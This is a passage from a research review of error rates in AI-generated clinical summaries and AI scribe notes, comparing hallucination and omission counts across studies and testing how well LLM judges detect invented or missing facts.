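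The effect was small, about half the usual difference between two runs on the same record. But ROUGE-L fell for all seven models that read the padded records, including Llama 3.3 and several released in 2026.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added an unconfirmed diagnosis to a passage in the record, worded as a possibility. The main model included it in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often occurs with the patient's main disease, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. When the model included the diagnosis, it nearly always still described it as a possibility. Ordinary quality scores didn't change.

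A clinician on the team read 24 of the pairs and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were real overcalls, meaning suspicions that the record gave no reason to raise. Seven of these 14 reached the summary, and five of those seemed likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. All seven would pass a check against the source text, because that text mentions the diagnosis. A summary can therefore be faithful to the record and still repeat a mistaken suspicion that an AI tool put there.

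### A hundred emergency visits

Most of these studies score whole summaries, but Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) counted individual errors in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They sampled 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department that ended with the patient going home. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised the doctor's note from each visit. The median length was about 800 words for the notes and 235 words for GPT-4's summaries. Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary against the note, section by section.

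Williams and colleagues call an error an inaccuracy if the note contains the correct information but the summary gets it wrong, and a hallucination if the note has nothing on the point. The percentages are the share of summaries with at least one error of each kind. The counts come from adding up the study's list of error types.

| Kind of error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Errors in GPT-4's summaries | Sections where GPT-4 made most of them |
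|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% | 10 | Plan (4 errors) |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% | 48 | Plan, other events during the visit |
| Omission | 50% | 47% | 64 | Physical examination (20% of summaries), history of the complaint (10%) |

33% of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, compared with 10% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's summaries were shorter and had far fewer inaccuracies, but they left out relevant content almost as often. The omissions included a cut on the left side, a heart murmur and concern about a paracetamol overdose.

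Many of the hallucinations came from gaps that would not exist in a hospital's own notes. The process that blacked out private details in the researchers' copies sometimes removed medical words too. GPT-4 filled these gaps 15 times, once with "headache". In the worst case, it wrote that the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine.

Another large group of errors concerned follow-up. GPT-4 invented specialist appointments 11 times and warnings about when to return seven times, although the prompt told it to add nothing. Models that rewrote radiology reports for patients also invented follow-up advice. Many of the additions were good advice for the patient's condition. Without the filled gaps and the invented follow-up advice, 47% of the summaries would have been free of errors.

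Whether such advice counts as an error depends on the annotation rules. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), annotators accept "Please take your medications as prescribed" even when the source doesn't mention it, because it is general medical advice, but they count an invented appointment as an error. Under these rules, some of GPT-4's seven warnings might pass, but the 11 appointments would not. A patient may wait weeks for a call from a neurologist whom nobody has contacted.

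An experienced emergency physician rated the possible harm of each error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was only 0.57, with omissions at 0.67 and hallucinations at 0.42. When these averages are multiplied by the error counts in the table, omissions account for about 60% of the total harm score. Two of the three most dangerous errors were also omissions. One summary left out that the staff had raised a stroke alarm, and another left out the patient's eye pressure, which can reveal a threat to sight.

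### Handoff notes with fewer hallucinations

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the 2024 New York study, found a different balance of errors in notes on patients admitted from the emergency department to a ward. Three emergency physicians reviewed the notes of 50 patients and rated the model's notes slightly lower for patient safety than the treating physicians' (4.06 against 4.50 out of 5).

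The reviewers found only five hallucinations, and none posed more than a mild risk. The system's design probably helped. Fixed rules copied the test results, vital signs, drugs and imaging conclusions from the record, and the language model, a version of Llama-2, wrote only the narrative parts. It had been trained on 1,500 examples that emergency physicians had helped to correct. In the San Francisco study, GPT-4 received one short instruction and no examples.

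The rate of incorrect content was 9.6% in the model's notes and 2.0% in the physicians'. In 13 of 150 ratings of the model's notes, a reviewer judged that missing information could cause a serious safety problem, one step below a threat to life. In 11 ratings, a reviewer judged that faulty logic could cause a problem of the same severity. The physicians' notes received no such ratings for missing information or faulty logic.

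The automatic scores instead favored the model's notes, which scored 0.39 on ROUGE-L against 0.15 for the physicians'. Much of this gap comes from the references. The team had spent 200 hours rewriting the physicians' notes to improve them, then used the new versions both to train the model and to score the results. The model, unlike the busy physicians, had therefore learned the style of the references.

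The two emergency studies can't be used to rank GPT-4 and Llama-2 because their reviewers judged the output differently. Reviewers in the San Francisco study counted every unsupported detail in a summary, while those in the New York study rated notes on scales alongside a physician's version. The New York study does show that a system can use several notes per patient and still produce few invented details.

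### What longer source texts do to errors

Omissions are the error most clearly linked to length. The best evidence comes from *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes*, in which models had to rewrite notes without shortening them. With notes of more than 2,000 words, the rewritten versions kept as little as 31% of the facts. When the researchers split the same notes into chunks and had the model rewrite each chunk separately, the share rose to 79%. In a second set of results, where the models had kept more from the start, it rose from 72% to 78%. The source text was the same each time, so sicker patients or harder notes can't explain the gain. Models seem to write outputs of a certain length regardless of the input's length, and to leave out what doesn't fit.

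After the notes were split, the source supported 87% of the facts in the output, down from 90%. The output also contained almost three times as many facts (297 compared with 101), so the number of unsupported facts rose from about 10 to about 39 per note. Hallucinations in this test increased with the amount that the model wrote. No study here shows that they increase with the length of the source text alone, and GPT-4 produced many of them from emergency notes of 800 words.

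A summary can contain errors of time, such as presenting an outdated diagnosis as current, only if the record includes some history. A single note can contain an outdated diagnosis, but a week of notes will usually contain more, along with the results that overturned them. None of these studies counts such errors by the number of days covered, so how much they increase with longer records is unknown.

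Length in tokens does little harm by itself, at least to recent models. When Liu and colleagues doubled the length of their records with repeated or empty text, the summaries hardly changed. The padding also doubled the compression ratio, which suggests that this ratio, like length, is a poor measure of difficulty. A model can ignore repeated text, but a record is harder to summarize when it is longer because more happened to the patient.

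In ordinary hospital data, a longer stay produces more documents, usually belongs to a sicker patient, and ends in a summary that has to leave out a larger share of the record. In MIMIC-IV-BHC, every source text is a single document, but the compression ratio still rises with length. ProbSum has shorter source texts than the upper two groups of MIMIC-IV-BHC and a compression ratio at least four times as high, and the model must also infer diagnoses. If a model omits more on one of these datasets than on the other, any of these differences could be the cause.

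Researchers could separate them by summarising the same stays in several ways. They could have a model summarise the first two days of a six-day stay and then all six, in at most 100 words and again in at most 300, and ask clinicians to count the omissions. If the longer record causes more omissions only under the tighter limit, compression is the likely cause, and a longer summary would help. To test the effect of having many documents, they could merge the six days into one chronological text without repetitions and run the model again. If outdated diagnoses then disappear from the summaries, the model had trouble combining the notes, and a hospital would gain more from tidying the record than from buying a model with a longer context.

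## Conversations between doctors and patients

A hospital stay produces a long written record, but the only source for an outpatient note may be the conversation between doctor and patient. An AI scribe records the visit, transcribes it and drafts the note from the transcript. Clinics rarely keep the recordings, so a colleague who reads the note a year later usually has nothing to check it against.

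Researchers have little public data on conversations between doctors and patients. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) lists a private collection of 802,000 real visits belonging to Nuance, a speech-recognition company. The paper's own dataset has 207 role-played or scripted visits and was then the largest public collection of complete visits with notes.

### Where ACI-Bench comes from

ACI-Bench contains 207 conversations between doctors and patients, which began as material for marketing demonstrations. Yim and colleagues, who built the dataset, work at the University of Washington, Microsoft and Nuance, a Microsoft company whose Dragon brand Microsoft uses to sell an AI scribe. In 112 of the conversations, a doctor talks to a volunteer who plays a patient from a list of symptoms. Medical experts created the other 95 from their knowledge of real visits. In 55 of these, the doctor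 also gives commands to a virtual assistant, and in the other 40 the doctor dictates parts of the note to a scribe.

A program drafted each note, and medical scribes or physicians checked and rewrote the draft. For realism, the makers added details to the notes that nobody mentions in the conversation, such as blood pressure readings, normal examination findings and sentences like "All questions were answered." Four annotators with medical backgrounds marked these passages, and a program deleted them.

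The annotators left some unsupported details in place, such as the "type II" in "diabetes type II", because deleting them would have damaged the note. A model that correctly writes "diabetes" can therefore score slightly lower than one that guesses the type. Fox and colleagues audited reference notes and found that the corrected notes still contain material errors.

Yim and colleagues compared 20 of their visits with 163 real family medicine visits from a remote scribe service.

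| | ACI-Bench | Real visits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in conversation | 1,203 | 1,505 |
| Sentences in conversation | 80 | 141 |
| Tokens in note | 492 | 683 |
| Share of the conversation's sentences that the note draws on | 49% | 34% |

The real conversations are longer, and two thirds of what people say in them does not appear in the note. Yim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes ACI-Bench a little easier than real work.

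Yim and colleagues group sections with different names and count an assessment and plan in all 207 notes, but Van Veen and colleagues used only the 126 notes with a section called "assessment and plan". The other 81 probably contain the same kind of information under other headings.

Yim and colleagues also ran a test that shows how much of an overlap score comes from standard phrasing. For each of 40 conversations, a program found the most similar conversation in the training data and returned that patient's note unchanged. These notes about the wrong patients averaged 40.5 on ROUGE-L, compared with 46.0 for the notes GPT-4 wrote for the right patients. MEDCON, which compares medical concepts, separated the two better (33.3 for the copied notes and 57.8 for GPT-4's), but a program that copied out the whole transcript scored 55.7 on it.

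### Why conversations are hard to summarise

An ACI-Bench conversation has about 55 turns, and the facts for one paragraph of the note may come from the beginning, the middle and the end. Annotators linked each sentence of a note to the parts of the conversation it came from. About 75% of the links in ACI-Bench and 67% in the real visits crossed another link, which means the note presents the facts in a different order from the conversation. The wording also differs, and linked passages had on average only 12% to 15% of their words in common.

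A fact in a conversation is often spread over more than one sentence. If a doctor asks whether a knee hurts on the stairs and the patient answers "only coming down", the model needs both sentences to write "knee pain when descending stairs". In ACI-Bench, 43% of the notes' sentences draw on such question-answer pairs.

Speakers also correct themselves. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, describe an ACI-Bench conversation in which the doctor proposes a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and then says "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One commercial scribe wrote "Thumb spica applied". Because the doctor mentioned a thumb spica, a check that only looks for the splint in the transcript would miss the error.

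Other facts are only implied. A patient who mentions that the water tablets ran out a month ago has stopped taking a heart medicine, though nobody says so. A scribe that lists the tablets as current medication could lead the next doctor to raise the dose of a drug the patient isn't taking.

Doctors may not mention normal findings during the conversation. A doctor who listens to a patient's chest and hears nothing unusual may say "that's fine", or say nothing. If the scribe leaves out the examination, a later reader may conclude that nobody listened to the lungs. If it writes the usual phrase, "lungs clear", the note contains a finding that the conversation doesn't support, even if it is true. ACI-Bench avoids this problem by deleting such phrases from its reference notes, but doctors who use a scribe have to add the missing findings themselves.

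Video can give a scribe some of the information that nobody says aloud. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that also processed video of simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong (2%), and only 10 of these errors were omissions. The rest were wrong entries, such as the wrong tablet strength.

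### A census of three commercial scribes

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published the most detailed count so far of errors made by commercial scribes. They work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools and so benefits if scribes need checking, but they used none of its products in the study and published their prompts and all the errors they found. They identify the three scribes only as A, B and C.

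The scribes wrote notes on the same 142 consultations:

- all 57 British consultations from PriMock57, with actors as patients
- 45 conversations from ACI-Bench
- 30 that the team wrote with deliberate traps for a scribe
- 10 that a team member wrote without knowing about the traps

Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation, in different formats, and the other scribes usually wrote one each, for a total of 565 notes. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

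Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. In each of eleven searches it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a misplaced "no", and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. The searches produced 13,678 candidate errors. The same model rated their importance, and the 5,898 it rated high or medium went on to the next stage.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a candidate if the scribe's wording was at all defensible. They agreed on accepting 423 candidates and disagreed on 812. A third model, GPT-5.4, accepted 195 of the disputed candidates, bringing the total to 618 verified errors, about one candidate in ten.

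Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one verified error. The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, but the three can't be ranked fairly on these figures because A received a finished transcript while B and C worked from audio. Scribe A also supplied half of the notes, which lowers the overall rate. Weighting the three products equally gives an average of 34.7%.

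The traps did not inflate the result, because notes for the consultations with traps contained errors less often (18.3%) than notes for the PriMock57 (43.4%) or ACI-Bench (28.3%) consultations. For the ten consultations without traps, 13.5% of notes had an error.

The count of 618 is less reliable than the share of notes, because two searches could find the same mistake and count it twice. When a model grouped errors that a single correction would fix, about 265 remained. A simpler method, which grouped errors with similar descriptions, left between 352 and 529.

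Two clinicians checked samples of candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A physician on the team confirmed 20 of 21 accepted errors, and an outside clinician confirmed all 12 in a separate sample. But the clinicians also confirmed all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in. Either the models had rejected real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. The samples are too small to tell which.

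The census has no notes written by clinicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the scribes make a patient's record better or worse.

### Allergies, identities and examinations that never happened

Fox and colleagues sorted the errors into 17 groups by the similarity of their descriptions. The table shows the six largest.

| Kind of error | Errors | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
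| Allergies and medication missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | The note gives half the paracetamol dose that the doctor prescribed |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Doctor's diagnosis missing | 53 | 22 | The doctor suspects gastroenteritis, and the note has only the advice |
| Invented calendar date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes 9 August 2026 |
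| Examination recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | A rash that the patient describes by telephone appears as an examination finding |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing that the clinic has yet to arrange appears as complete |

Errors in the largest group could lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needs or to prescribe a harmful one. In a recorded consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, but Scribe B noted an allergy to aspirin. If the patient is having a heart attack, a doctor who believes the note might withhold aspirin, which could save the patient's life. Other notes omitted the patient's answer about allergies, although the doctor was prescribing a drug. One scribe also replaced ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, with the blood pressure drug nifedipine.

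The census design probably inflated the number of invented names, because a scribe connected to a hospital's records would already know who the patient is. Excluding invented names, 27.3% of the notes would contain an error, and excluding invented dates as well, 24.8% would. But the scribes' tendency to fill gaps with specific details matters for more than names. GPT-4 did the same when it guessed at blacked-out words in the emergency notes from San Francisco. If a note says "aspirin allergy" where it should say "[inaudible]", the doctor has no reason to ask the patient again.

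Scribes B and C recorded examinations for consultations in which nobody could have examined the patient. In one telephone call, the doctor says an examination would normally come next but isn't possible, yet Scribe C's note has a physical examination section that describes the patient's rash. A second doctor who sees the patient a week later might compare the rash with that description and conclude that it has changed, even though the description came only from the patient. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of the 142 consultations took place by telephone, so they can't calculate a rate from the ten affected consultations.

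Recording a planned test as done is closely related to a certainty error. A colleague who reads that an ECG was done will not order one. In a similar case, a doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed.

Only Scribe A left out the diagnosis, and it did so in both of its formats, so the omission probably comes from how the product structures its notes. A vendor could fix this more easily than a tendency to invent facts.

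### Asgari and colleagues' count by sentence

Asgari and colleagues reported a much lower figure in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. All of them worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe, and the first prompts they tested came from its product. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4.

One study included 18 experiments, each with 25 consultations and their notes, for a total of 450 notes. Fifty doctors took part, and two of them checked each note. They compared every sentence of the note with the transcript to find hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript with the note to find omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

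| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors among these | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, meaning that it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, so Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. However, the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The counts are not perfectly comparable, because a patient may mention the same fact in several sentences.

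For the major errors, they then estimated the risk with a method based on safety rules for medical devices. It combines two ratings:

- **Consequence** has five levels. The lowest is a minor injury with quick recovery. The fourth includes the death or permanent disability of one patient, and the fifth the same harm to several patients.
- **Likelihood** also has five levels, from "very low" (errors in under 1% of cases) to "very high" (over 90%).

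This is more informative than an error count, because a rare error that could kill someone and a frequent one that causes inconvenience need different responses. But each experiment had only 25 notes, so a single faulty note is 4% of the sample. The method can therefore give a "very low" likelihood only when there are no errors, and 25 notes without an error don't show that the true rate is below 1%.

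The two overall rates also average very different experiments, so the 1.47% figure doesn't describe any one product. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it. This produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 when it was prompted to write the note directly. In another, clinicians wrote the notes, which had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's. In a third, GPT-4 was given a deliberately bad note to fix.

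Improving the prompt over four versions reduced major omissions from 61 to 0 in notes with a fixed format. The revisions added rules such as always recording whether the patient has drug allergies. Asgari and colleagues compared the prompts on the same consultations, however, so the best version may do less well on new ones.

### From sentences to notes

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives the range of published hallucination rates as 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate, which is low partly because they divided by the number of sentences. The share of notes that contain an error is a more useful measure, because a doctor signs a whole note.

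If every sentence has the same probability p of containing a hallucination, and the sentences are independent of each other, the probability that a note of n sentences contains at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sentence independently has a 0.0147 probability of containing a hallucination, the probability that a 20-sentence note contains at least one is 0.256 (1 − 0.9853²⁰), or about one note in four. For major hallucinations alone, the probability per sentence is 0.0065, and about one note in eight contains one.

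The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences, which raises the estimated chance that a note contains any hallucination to 35%. At the same rate per sentence, the chance would be 52% for a note as long as those in ACI-Bench (49 sentences) and 62% for one as long as the real family medicine notes (66 sentences). The same error rate can therefore be reported as 1.47% of sentences or 62% of notes, depending on the unit and the length of the notes.

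Errors are not independent, though, because a poor recording or a confusing patient can cause several in one note. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, found 127 errors in 44 notes. Errors spread at random would have left only two or three notes without any, but 13 had none. The true share of notes with a hallucination in Asgari and colleagues' data is therefore probably below 35%. It can't be above 42%, since the 191 hallucinated sentences can affect at most 191 of the 450 notes.

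There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, and omissions made up 90% of all the errors. The omission rate (3.45%) is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate (1.47%) because omissions are measured against the sentences in the transcript, which has almost four times as many sentences as the note.

### Why omissions are 23% of errors in one study and 86% in another

The next table compares the census with three studies that counted errors in other ways. The percentages for Asgari and colleagues and for Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, were calculated from their published counts.

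| Study | Who ran it | Who looked for errors | Notes with an error | Omissions as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Composo, which sells evaluation tools | Language models | 31% of 565 | 23% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Tortus AI, which sells a scribe | Two doctors per note, with the transcript | Unknown | 90% |
| Biro and colleagues | MedStar Health, a hospital group | The doctor who had read out the script | 70% of 44 | 83% and 54% (two products) |
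| Taylor and colleagues | UC Davis Health, a hospital system testing a scribe | The patient's own doctor, from memory | 32% of 356 | 45% |

Fox and colleagues also cite two studies in which most errors were omissions. The share was 76.3% in Anderson and colleagues' test of five scribe products, and 86.3% in Kernberg and colleagues' study of notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) had seven products summarise eight scenarios, and omissions were again the most common error.

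Part of the spread comes from differences between the products. Biro and colleagues tested two scribes on the same scripts, which came from recordings of real visits, and had the same people review the output of both. The shares still differed by 29 percentage points.

The strictness of the reviewer also changes the results. To measure this effect, Fox and colleagues took 115 of their notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review the errors again under a more lenient instruction, which was to keep any error that a reasonable reader would want corrected, even a minor one.

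| Reviewer | Candidates accepted | Notes with an error | Omissions as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| All three models, strict (the census method) | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The same notes can therefore have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on a few sentences in the reviewer's instructions. Fox and colleagues report that two scribe vendors found similar effects on their own products. Vachhani and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 35.2%, which fell to 9.1% when they stopped counting reasonable medical inferences as hallucinations. Bergman and colleagues found errors in 24.4% of notes when they used an automated reviewer and in 6.2% when clinicians reviewed the notes without one.

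The strictness of the review explains less about omissions. Their share of the errors ranged only from 22% to 34% in this experiment, well below the 54% to 86% in the human audits. Fox and colleagues write that differences in method alone could produce a spread as wide as the one among those audits, but their experiment changed only the review. Omissions made up just 31% of the sampled candidates from the searches, so even a reviewer who accepted every candidate could not have reached 54%. The same team found that language models are poor at noticing what a note leaves out, so the searches may have missed many omissions.

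The number of omissions also depends on how they are defined. When Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 omissions that the reviewers had rejected, it judged that 10 had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. If a penicillin allergy appears in the patient's history but not in the list of allergies, the census doesn't count this as an omission. Other annotation schemes do, and a doctor who checks only the list before prescribing would miss the allergy.

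Human reviewers who work from memory can miss omissions too. Taylor and colleagues asked 31 doctors to rate notes on their own patients, after a median delay of 3.9 hours. They counted as an omission anything missing from the note that the doctor would have included. Biro and colleagues point out that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find, because they have to remember what is missing, whereas an invented fact appears in the note. The doctors in the Taylor study found omissions in 18% of notes and hallucinations in 11.5%, and both figures may be too low.

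Those doctors also rated how much harm each error could do, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). They rated errors in 19 notes (5.3%) as 4 or 5. One note included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor had not suggested. The 5.3% can't be compared with the 77% of graded census errors that counted as critical, because Fox and colleagues had removed most minor errors before grading.

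Broad quality ratings can hide errors. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products left something out of their notes, yet every product's notes were rated "good" or "excellent".

Two studies' results can be much closer when they use the same unit. In the census, 15.4% of notes had at least one verified omission, compared with 18% in the Taylor study. The agreement may be a coincidence, because strict language models and busy doctors could each have missed different omissions. But comparing omissions as a share of all errors, 23% and 45%, greatly exaggerates the difference in how often notes lack something important.

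## Automatic checks against the source text

Doctors can't compare every AI-written note with a transcript or a week of hospital records, so researchers have tried using a second language model, called an LLM judge, to check the notes. Its prompt contains the source text, the summary and an instruction to look for errors, and it returns a score, a yes-or-no verdict or a list of errors. Unlike overlap metrics and the radiology score GREEN, an LLM judge doesn't need a reference summary, so a hospital can run it on every new note.

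A judge can find invented details more easily than omissions. In the X-ray example from the first section, it can check the invented "mild pulmonary oedema" against the findings, but nothing in the summary indicates that the nodule is missing.

### Training a judge on damaged summaries

Because physicians' grades are expensive, Aali and colleagues wanted to train a judge without them. Their method, MedVAL, has GPT-4o write texts with deliberate errors, so the intended severity is known in advance. The researchers defined four severity levels with physicians, then asked GPT-4o for an output at one of these levels for each of 2,000 source texts.

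| Level | Requested damage (δ) | Errors in the output | What a hospital should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no risk | 0 | None that matter clinically | No expert review needed |
| 2, low risk | 0.33 | Subtle, unlikely to influence a decision | Review optional |
| 3, moderate risk | 0.67 | Could plausibly affect a decision | Review required |
| 4, high risk | 1 | Could lead to a wrong or unsafe decision | An expert must rewrite the text |

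Each damaged output has a clean partner, which is the expert's reference summary where the dataset has one and an ordinary GPT-4o output where it doesn't. GPT-4o then grades both versions against the source text on the same scale. A filter keeps the pair only if the grades roughly match the request:

C = a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²

S = 1 − C / 6

Here a is the grade of the clean version, b is the grade of the damaged one, and S is the consistency score. The first term penalises errors found in the clean version. The second penalises a damaged version graded better or worse than requested, and the third does the same for the difference between the two grades. C can't exceed 6, which it reaches when the grader rates the clean version dangerous and a high-risk version flawless. Aali and colleagues kept pairs with S of at least 0.9.

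Suppose GPT-4o is asked for a moderate-risk version of the X-ray summary (δ = 2/3) and deletes the word "new" before "9 mm nodule". If it then grades the clean version 0 and the damaged one 1/3, C is 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.22 and S is 0.96. The filter keeps the pair, and the judge is trained on the graded level (low risk) rather than the requested one. If the grading step finds no error, C is 4/9 + 4/9 = 0.89 and S is 0.85, so the filter discards the pair. The filter therefore tolerates a disagreement of one risk level but not two.

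The filter kept 1,131 of the 2,000 examples. The smallest model in the study, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, performed better when trained on these than on the full set, with an F1 score over the four levels of 42.9% compared with 33.4%. But the filter only measures whether GPT-4o's grades are consistent with the examples it wrote. If GPT-4o misses a certain kind of omission both when writing and when grading, the faulty pair passes.

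### The test on 840 graded outputs

The 840 outputs cover the six tasks listed in the section on patients' questions. A language model wrote each one at a randomly chosen level of error severity. Twelve physicians then graded the outputs without knowing that the model had been asked for errors. Levels 1 and 2 counted as safe, and levels 3 and 4 as unsafe.

| Judge | F1 for safe or unsafe, before training | After training |
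|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 15.3% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 68.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 80.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| Average | 66.2% | 82.8% |

Llama 3.2 accounts for about four fifths of the average gain. Without it, the average rises only from 78.9% to 83.3%, and GPT-4o, the best judge before training, did not improve on this measure. The result is still useful to a hospital that can't send records to an outside company, because a model small enough to run on its own computers came close to GPT-4o.

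The published figures leave some doubt about how many unsafe outputs the judges caught. Aali and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of unsafe outputs that a judge finds, but their accuracy figures match the sensitivity column only if it covers a class that makes up about 56% of the test set. The physicians graded 44% of the outputs unsafe and 56% safe, so the column probably gives the share of safe outputs that the judge recognised. In that case, training raised GPT-4o's detection of unsafe outputs from 86.1% to 90.6%, and its false alarms on safe ones from 16.5% to 20.8%. If the column is labelled correctly, GPT-4o's detection of unsafe outputs instead fell from 83.5% to 79.2% after training.

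The 44% isn't a natural error rate, because the researchers had requested most of the errors, and it makes the judge's flags look more reliable than they would be at a lower rate. If only 50 of 1,000 real summaries were unsafe, the trained GPT-4o would, at the rates above, catch 45 of them and also flag 198 of the 950 safe ones. Fewer than one flag in five would be right, compared with nearly four in five on the test set.

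The comparison with overlap metrics is more reliable, since both methods were tested on the same outputs. On the 190 X-ray impressions, the trained GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.83 with the physicians' grades, compared with 0.26 for ROUGE-L, 0.16 for RadGraph and 0.14 for BERTScore. Planted errors probably raise all these correlations by making the differences between outputs larger, but the overlap metrics still correlated poorly with the physicians' grades.

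Of the errors physicians found, 45.7% were fabricated claims and only 14.0% were missing claims. In most clinician audits of AI scribes, omissions made up about half of the errors or more. A high score on this test therefore mainly shows that a judge can find content that shouldn't be there.

### Five hundred pairs of notes with one known error

To test omissions separately, Fox and colleagues needed notes known to lack a particular fact. They started with the fact lists and corrected notes from their audit of reference notes, added consultations of their own, and built test pairs, each containing a sound note and a faulty copy of it. The copy lacks one fact in 298 pairs and contains one added or altered statement in the other 202. They later excluded five omission pairs because a prompt-writing program had already used those consultations, leaving 293.

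Removing a fact from a note is difficult because the same fact can appear in more than one place, as 32% of them did. A penicillin allergy, for example, might appear in the patient's history and again in the plan as the reason for choosing another antibiotic. A panel of models from different developers rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because a trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark therefore also includes partial removals. The fact is completely gone in 150 of the 293 pairs, a fragment remains in 86, and the note still states the fact in full somewhere else in 57.

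The eight judge designs were all combinations of three choices. The judge either checked only that the transcript supports the note, or also checked that nothing important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. And it answered once, or eight times with the answers combined. All eight ran on the same GPT-family model. The measure is paired discrimination:

D = (pairs in which the faulty note scores lower + half of the ties) / all pairs

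A judge that guesses gets a D of 0.5. The judge that gave a single score for support and completeness ordered 27% of the omission pairs correctly and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its D on these pairs is 0.27 + 0.63 / 2 = 0.585.

| The judge checks for | Answer | Times asked | D, added or altered content | D, omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes or no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Support | Yes or no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
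| Support | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The four designs without a completeness check were not told to look for omissions, so their low scores are expected. The best of the other four, which were told to look for omissions, scored only 0.63.

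Even that figure overstates how well the check would work in a hospital, which has no sound copy of the note for comparison. When each note was checked on its own, the best-scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones. The two yes-or-no designs that checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the sound ones.

A Gemini model given two of the same prompts also scored higher on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). It was better on single notes, where one of the designs caught about 20% of omissions with 2% false alarms. How much a judge misses therefore depends partly on the model, though the Gemini model could reason briefly before answering and the GPT model could not.

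### Why "is anything missing?" is a poor question

A judge can check a statement in the note by comparing its words with the transcript. To find omissions, a model has to work out everything the note should contain and look for each item in the note, and a prompt that asks for one overall verdict doesn't make it do so. Fox and colleagues also cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine, which found that models are much worse at spotting deleted text than inserted text, even when given the original. Its explanation is that the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate each token to others in the prompt, has nothing to attend to where text is absent.

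If this is right, rewording the question should do little, and a list of facts to check should help. The evidence fits both predictions. One judge, taken from Composo's own product, had a prompt stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line left D on omissions near chance (0.52 before, 0.51 after), and adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 0.56. Automatically rewriting prompts and keeping the better versions produced no improvement that carried over to new consultations.

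The next table separates the effect of a list from the effect of more time to reason, using 131 omission pairs held out from the prompt-writing program.

| What the judge received | D, omissions |
|---|---|
| One open question, no reasoning | 0.57 |
| The same question and a list of the transcript's facts | 0.63 |
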